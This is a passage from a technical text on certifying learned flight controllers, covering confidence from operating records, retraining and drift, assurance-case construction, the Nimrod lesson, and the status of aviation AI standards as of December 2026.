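Fleet growth uses up confidence in a similar way. Bishop and colleagues simulate five vehicles that run for two years without an accident. That record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, five times what the fleet has completed and enough for the five vehicles to run for ten years. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the supported period stays above 15 months. A single accident would eliminate the confidence, because the calculation depends on the possibility that the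 system has no dangerous fault.

In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that widening authority on the basis of accident-free exposure alone puts the public at undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same flaw. This seems right, because if the only reason to allow the first 1,000 hours is that they will produce evidence, the people nearby bear a risk that nobody has bounded. Koopman proposes building up the safety case instead of relying on the test record. In the rule above, the staged rescues and the simulator checks contribute part of that safety case.

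### What survives retraining

The calculations so far assume that the controller and its use stay the same. A retrained network may fail in a situation that the old version handled many times. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reliability testing must use the same version of the software, and that data from earlier versions of a learned component is probably unusable because nobody can explain what changed. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit.

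Not everything is lost, however:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Clean hours and rescue rate | Start again, apart from any partial credit |
| Proofs about the network's commands | Rerun them on the new weights |
| Stability margins found in simulation | Measure them again |
| Watchdog that reads the network's internal values | Refit it |
| Proof that the backup can recover the plant | Keep it if the plant, limits and backup are the same |
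| Measured share of rescues that fail | Treat it as doubtful |
| Plant model, flight data and past failures | Keep them |

As described earlier, an advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers can verify the fallback once and keep the result when they change the controller. This holds for a proof that covers every possible command, but not for a measured success rate, because a monitor's effectiveness depends on the controller it guards, as Bishop and colleagues note.

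Suppose a network needs 1,000 rescues in 100,000 hours. Of these, 990 are easy and always succeed, and one of the ten hard ones fails. Retraining then removes 900 of the easy cases. The network now needs a tenth as many rescues, but the accident rate hasn't changed, because the ten hard cases remain and one still fails. Multiplying the new rescue rate by the old failure share of one in 1,000 would underestimate the accident rate by a factor of ten.

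*Regression tests* check whether a new version has lost something the old one could do. Engineers can replay recorded states through both versions and examine the largest differences in command, then run both in closed-loop simulation on every scenario that has caused trouble before. This takes hours instead of months and can stop a bad update before it reaches the plant. But passing doesn't restore the clean hours, since the tests mostly cover problems engineers already know about. A pass is even weaker evidence if the team also trains on those scenarios, so the team should keep some of them out of the training data.

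There is a middle course between discarding the old record and reusing all of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an automated vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. Dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% prior confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in either season.

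After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence is 84.4% that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios from earlier testing raises this to 89.9%, only about as much as 120 more clean summer scenarios would. Collecting more winter data eventually adds almost nothing.

That example keeps the vehicle's software fixed, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) takes a similar conservative approach to new software that people think is better than the old. For a retrained network, the 90% is hard to justify. Weather records can show that summer is easier than winter, but there is no equivalent record for comparing two sets of weights. If the new version never did worse than the old in 3,000 representative scenarios, that would show it does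 worse in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rare case that causes an accident could easily be among those.

An updated network should probably drop back at least one step in authority and run alongside the old version first. Small, infrequent updates are easier to test than constant ones, and they leave each version in service long enough to build an operating record.

### When the plant changes and the network doesn't

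A frozen network can also become less safe as actuators wear, sensors age or operators use the plant in new conditions. Engineers call this *drift*, and it also matters when they interpret the operating record. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance. JSR's 35-day trial took place in winter, so it has the same problem for predicting summer performance.

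*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the safety argument for an automated vehicle as something that must stay valid across future releases. It describes *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the argument's claims still hold. For the altitude hold, useful indicators include the rescue rate, the amount of elevator movement, how unusual the sensor readings are compared with the training data, and the simulator's one-step prediction error.

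A slow change is easy to miss in any single reading, so engineers can add up the errors. With $e_t$ as the average error on day $t$, a standard method calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \kappa)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance $\kappa$ stops ordinary scatter from building up. Suppose the daily error in climb rate normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and a threshold of 1.0, false alarms come about once in two and a half years, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. If wear shifts the average error to 0.3, the alarm comes after about six days. A second sum with the signs reversed catches drift in the other direction.

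An alarm should first reduce the network's authority and then start an investigation. Retraining may be the wrong response. If a sensor has slipped out of calibration, repairing it preserves the existing evidence, while retraining adapts the network to the fault and means gathering evidence again. If the plant has changed, engineers also have to recalculate the fallback's margins.

### Learning during operation

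A controller that learns while it operates is updated slightly at every step, so there is no record for its current weights and no time to run regression tests. Drift is also harder to detect, because the controller adapts to the change that the monitor is meant to pick up.

Engineers can test the learning process instead of any one set of weights, but each trial then has to start afresh and counts as a single sample, however long it lasts. The learning controller on the Cessna Citation had 26 trials in which it kept learning throughout, and two failed. That is compatible with a failure chance of about 22% per trial, although both failures came from a deliberately large flap movement, so the trials don't represent ordinary flying. For this purpose, an hour of flight data amounts to a few dozen samples, even at many readings a second.

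Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move toward onboard training gradually. At first, networks will train only on the ground and stay frozen in orbit. Later, operators will keep training them on the ground with new data and send up periodic updates. Training on board may follow, and safety would then depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails because little testing can happen beforehand. They say engineers have not yet established concrete verification steps for any of these phases, and draft aviation standards leave adaptive systems out.

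If the plant changes slowly, the second arrangement can provide most of the benefit of the third. A copy of the network learns from live data with its outputs disconnected, while the frozen version stays in control. Every few weeks, engineers freeze the copy, test it as they would any other update, and decide whether to install it. This is too slow for an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail, because the controller has to learn within seconds. The case for allowing that depends almost entirely on having a fallback that can still fly the damaged aircraft.

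## Writing the assurance case and seeking approval

A team seeking approval to put a learned controller into service already has proofs, simulation results, hazard analyses and flight logs. None of these shows by itself that the aircraft is safe, so the assurance case connects them in a single argument. British regulators have long required such cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Civil aviation has relied more on detailed standards such as DO-178C, which requires traceable code, and a neural network can't meet that requirement.

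### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is built from *claims*, statements that are either true or false, such as "the backup recovers the aircraft within 20 metres". The *context* specifies the aircraft, software version and weather that the claim applies to. *Evidence* might be a proof, a test result or an operating record. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development work together with a checkable statement of fact about that product, so flight logs become evidence only when somebody states what they show, for example that the aircraft lost no more than 18 metres in any of 40 recoveries.

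The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly, and they often draw the result as a tree.

A *defeater* is a reason the case might be wrong. Suppose the 40 recoveries are the evidence for the 20-metre claim. If someone finds a recovery that took 30 metres, the claim is false. If the altimeter was lagging, the evidence is unreliable. If all 40 recoveries were in calm air, the evidence may be accurate, but it doesn't support a claim about turbulence. This gap is easy to overlook because every measurement is correct. The team can respond by testing in turbulence, changing the design, or adding "in calm air" to the context.

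### A case for the learned altitude hold

Take the frozen, outer-loop altitude hold from the previous section, with its 2-degree limit on target pitch, 300 clean hours and 3,000 successful staged rescues. The team wants permission for another 100 hours, so its main claim could be:

> Over the next 100 flight hours, the chance that the learned altitude hold takes the aircraft more than 100 metres below its selected height is at most 0.1%.

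The context is one aircraft and one software version, flying at 100 metres per second and at least 1,000 metres above the ground, in nothing worse than light turbulence, with a pilot on board. The skeleton below shows the supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence, and the step that supplies it | A defeater to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the important hazards | Hazard analysis of every signal between components, from the search for failed assumptions | The analysis left out a mode that pilots use |
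| The worst permitted command leaves enough height for a recovery | Descent calculation from setting authority limits; flights with a dummy controller | The aircraft sinks faster when heavily loaded |
| The monitor detects danger in time | Analysis of the switching rule; hardware-in-the-loop tests | The altimeter freezes |
| The backup can recover the aircraft wherever the monitor may switch | Stability margins and recoverable set from the backup design; staged rescues | Damage or ice has changed the aircraft |
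| No single fault disables both the network and the fallback | Dependency lists and disconnection tests from the study of fallback failures | Both use the same altimeter |
| The network needs rescue less than once in 100 hours | Ground tests; 300 clean hours from the live trials | The hours were mostly in calm air |
| The evidence still applies | Version records and drift alarms from the rules for updates | A sensor has changed since the tests |

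The 0.1% is the rescue rate multiplied by the share of rescues that fail, as calculated in the previous section. Each of those two figures is an upper limit with 95% confidence, so the team can be only about 90% confident that both hold. The team should state this in the case, since a reader could easily take 0.1% for a firm limit.

The claim about shared faults is the weakest. If the simulator never froze the altimeter during the 3,000 staged rescues, their success is not evidence that a rescue would work with a frozen altimeter. If 1% of real rescues failed through a shared fault, the risk over 100 hours would be about 1%, ten times the limit. Staging 3,000 rescues on real equipment would provide much better evidence, but it would be expensive. It is probably easier to give the monitor its own height sensor, then show item by item that the remaining shared parts can't disable both controllers.

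It helps to write this skeleton before most of the testing, when adding a sensor is still cheap. Each claim should have a named owner. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, holds the designer responsible for how an AI system performs and warns that describing AI in human terms obscures that responsibility.

### Arguing that the network is well made

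There are two main strategies for the part of the case that concerns the network. One is to argue that developers specified, trained and tested it properly. The best-known method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each with a template for the corresponding part of the argument. For the altitude hold, they would look roughly like this:

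1. Set the scope by describing the network's job and the system-level safety requirements that depend on it.
2. Turn those into requirements for the network, such as never commanding a descent when the aircraft is already well below its selected height.
3. Specify the data, then check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the network, and justify its design and the training method.
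5. Verify it against the requirements, using data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the system, and check that it still meets the requirements with real sensors and timing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar approach called *learning assurance*. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well on inputs it didn't train on. EASA's process is called "W-shaped" because it adds a cycle of data management, training and verification to the V-shaped cycle of design and testing that aviation already uses.

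Developers also have to define an *operational design domain* for the network, which is more detailed than the aircraft's operating envelope. For the altitude hold, the envelope might allow speeds of 90 to 110 metres per second. The network's domain would also describe how often each speed occurs with each level of turbulence, so that engineers could check whether the training data was representative. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets such objectives without specifying how to meet them. They propose a step-by-step method and apply it to a collision-avoidance system, but caution that it covers only part of what a complete assurance case needs.

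The industry's draft standard for machine learning concentrates on the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that this concerns the FAA, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. The FAA would rather see evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, how much those outputs change when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers every valid input.

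This strategy can be enough when a mistake does little harm. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser, the level D network described earlier, replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and recorded this in an approved *issue paper*, the FAA's tool for settling unusual questions on a particular project. The network had to meet the usual requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

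Good development practice alone is not enough for a controller whose failure could destroy an aircraft, because nobody has established how much testing or what quality of data would justify the necessary confidence. Reinforcement learning makes the data stage harder still, because it has no labelled examples to check.

### Arguing that the surrounding system is safe

The alternative is to argue that the system stays safe whatever the network does. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, starts from the DO-178C requirement that software should do what is specified and nothing else. Developers can test whether a network does its job, but they can't rule out unexpected behavior. Cofer's solution is runtime assurance, which prevents such behavior from making the aircraft act dangerously.

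In Cofer's example, a network uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Three monitors make their own estimates using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and another component makes the aircraft continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the estimates to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A separate monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

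The Collins team demonstrated this arrangement with deliberately badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The accompanying assurance argument rests on the architecture, the variety of monitors, the stopping rules, and a proof that the selector and the component that issues the stop command follow their specifications, so it doesn't require the network to be accurate.

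Taxiing suits this strategy well because the aircraft can stop, and several sensors can measure its distance from the centreline. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself. For a network that chooses tactics in air combat, they probably cannot, because a monitor would need to recognise a bad tactical decision.

The FAA poses three questions of its own about runtime assurance:

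- Did the developers design the monitor's model of safe behaviour correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main controller?
- How confident can anyone be in the backup's guarantee?

The second question is the objection discussed earlier, and the answer for the altitude hold is weak because the four-gain backup already performs well.

The network's quality matters even with a good fallback. If the network needed rescue once a minute and one rescue in 1,000 failed, a rescue would fail about every 17 hours. The team therefore needs some evidence that rescues are infrequent. The altitude-hold case combines the strategies, using the fallback to limit the harm from each mistake and the ground tests and flight record to show that mistakes are uncommon.

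The assurance case can reasonably rely mainly on the surrounding system when sensors can measure the danger directly, the backup controller can recover from every state where it may have to take over, and the two controllers share few possible faults. If any of these conditions fails, the case has to depend more on the network, and the team should usually reduce the network's authority.

The FAA and NASA are also studying a more general structure for assurance arguments called the *Overarching Properties*. It requires developers to show that they have defined the right behaviour (*intent*), that the system behaves that way (*correctness*), and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (*innocuity*). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A well-made network helps mostly with correctness, but a fallback can provide evidence of innocuity for the hazards its monitor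 covers.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and interpret ambiguous results favourably. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, and she developed the hazard analysis behind the Have Leash requirements for this purpose. She has also pointed out that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety.

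The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, is the standard example. Fuel ignited after the aircraft refuelled in the air. BAE Systems had recently led the work of preparing a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but presented the work as finished.

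Independent review is the usual remedy and is worth having, but the Nimrod already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without properly checking it. Reviewers need the raw data, enough time to rerun some of the analysis, and the power to stop the trial. For the altitude hold, a reviewer could choose the faults for 50 staged rescues without telling the team in advance. Haddon-Cave also recommended much shorter cases, written by people close to the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming the aircraft was safe.

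Another remedy is to record defeaters in the case and keep them there, including any that remain unresolved. This gives people a reason to look for problems and shows later readers which objections the team considered. But the team may list only objections it can answer. A list with no unresolved defeaters should make a reviewer suspicious, particularly for a new kind of controller.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, first proposed in 2020, makes this more systematic. It requires the team to investigate defeaters until no remaining doubt could reasonably change the decision, and to record the minor doubts that it accepts. It also tests how well evidence distinguishes a claim from a *counterclaim*. A simple way to do this is to calculate

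$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{counterclaim})}.$$

Suppose the claim is that the altitude hold needs rescue once in 1,000 hours, and the counterclaim is once in 100. The chance of 300 hours without a rescue is 74% under the claim and 5% under the counterclaim, so that record favours the claim by about 15 to 1. Now suppose the claim is that no shared fault exists, and the evidence is 3,000 rescues in a simulator that leaves out shared faults. The rescues would succeed equally often whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

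These replies answer much of Leveson's criticism, because looking for defeaters is close to the search for harm that she recommends. They don't remove the commercial pressure to get approval. They also don't supply the missing evidence that assurance cases make systems safer, so it seems sensible to use the case to organise hazard analysis and testing rather than replace them.

### How strict the requirements have to be

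Aviation sets the amount of evidence according to the harm that a failure could cause. Engineers first carry out a safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, then give each function and component a development assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths |
| B | Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a large loss of safety margin |
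| C | Major | A significant increase in the crew's workload |
| D | Minor | A slight increase in workload or inconvenience |
| E | None | No effect on safety |

The level depends on the network's function, not its performance. The altitude adviser is level D, but an inner-loop controller on a passenger aircraft could be level A, because a sudden wrong command might cause loss of control.

The FAA also considers the type of operation, since society accepts more risk from a research flight or a small drone than from an airliner. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. A team that wants to put a network in the inner loop could therefore face much less demanding requirements by starting with a small drone.

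### What the authorities accept in December 2026

No aviation authority yet has a complete, settled process for certifying learned controllers. The proposed industry standard is called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, describes the draft. The first issue covers only networks trained by supervised learning (on labelled examples) and frozen before use. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue.

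The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Any reinforcement-learning standard will come after that study, so developers will probably wait considerably longer for one.

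In Europe, EASA is writing its own AI rules. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that it had not yet done so. EASA had also not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal, although the comment period had closed in March.

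EASA is further ahead in its technical guidance. In June 2026, it released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version. Developers of reinforcement-learning controllers have draft guidance to work from, but this doesn't mean that EASA will approve their controllers.

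EASA's earlier position was much narrower. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency would initially accept only supervised learning done before use, and no network at level A or B. In the meantime, EASA handles projects through special conditions and other project-specific agreements.

EASA's proposals are partly a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's obligations for AI safety components in products now begin on 2 August 2028. But for civil aviation, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to aviation law, so a developer still has to follow EASA's rules.

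The United States has taken a more case-by-case approach. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk projects, settle the evidence for each in an issue paper, and turn the results into general guidance later. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA scheduled a draft policy statement for the end of that year and papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen networks might be possible between 2027 and 2029, and expected systems that learn in service to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

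A later US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It appeared in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024, so it is better evidence of the problem than of the FAA's current position.

The main documents compare as follows:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
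|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Frozen networks trained by supervised learning, up to level C | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Study of reinforcement learning for ED-324 | Gaps in the standard | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |
| EASA's first proposal (NPA 2025-07) | Supervised and unsupervised learning, with people involved | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Application to particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
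| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposed version |
| FAA roadmap | Plans and principles, beginning with low-risk frozen networks | Published July 2024 |

### Routes for a learned inner loop

A frozen reinforcement-learning controller in the inner loop of a passenger aircraft cannot currently get ordinary approval, because its training method is outside the draft standard and its function is probably above level C. A controller that adapts in flight faces a third obstacle, because both the draft standard and the FAA's first approvals are for networks that stay fixed.

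Developers might try to get around the first obstacle by training a second network on labelled examples of the first network's commands. This would technically be supervised learning. It makes sense when the examples come from a trusted source, such as the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks copied. But if they come from an unverified reinforcement-learning controller, an accurate copy will reproduce its mistakes, so an authority would have good reason to ask for evidence about the original controller too.

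An experimental airworthiness certificate is the most direct way to get flight experience. The FAA notes that operators can learn about AI on experimental aircraft without the assurance that airline service would require. The agency revised its guidance on these certificates in 2026, including how long they last for research and development (AviationPros, *FAA Publishes Order 8130.2M, Updating Guidance for Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*). EASA's first proposal also allows for what the agency calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). An experimental certificate lets a team collect evidence but not carry paying passengers, and the evidence still has to fit a later approval process.

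Developers can also keep the network on the ground and use it as a design tool. For example, reinforcement learning could search for the altitude hold's four gains, and engineers would then check the margins and certify the result as a conventional controller. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products and evidence however they created them, so using AI to find the gains would not remove any of the usual checks. This approach avoids having to certify a network but gives up most of a network's flexibility.

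Relying on an assured fallback is the most promising route for a network that must be used in flight, but also the least settled. ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows a lower level for one part of a system if an accident would require two independent parts to fail. For a catastrophic failure, if one part is level A, the other can be as low as level C. In principle, a level A fallback could be paired with a level C network, and C is the highest level the draft standard covers.

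Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the required assurance level simply because a network is part of a larger system. A truly independent fallback is a stronger reason to lower it, but the applicant would have to persuade EASA that the fallback is independent. An altimeter shared by the network and the fallback could undermine the whole argument. The draft standard would also still not cover reinforcement learning at level C, so the team would need a project-specific agreement on evidence about the network.

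The fallback route is most plausible on a naturally stable aircraft, where a simple backup has time to take over. An unstable aircraft needs a far more capable backup, so the applicant should probably propose an outer-loop role for the learned controller first. Either way, the applicant should discuss an outline of the assurance case with the authority before the main test campaign, because the authority may reject the argument for independence or ask for evidence that requires a different test.
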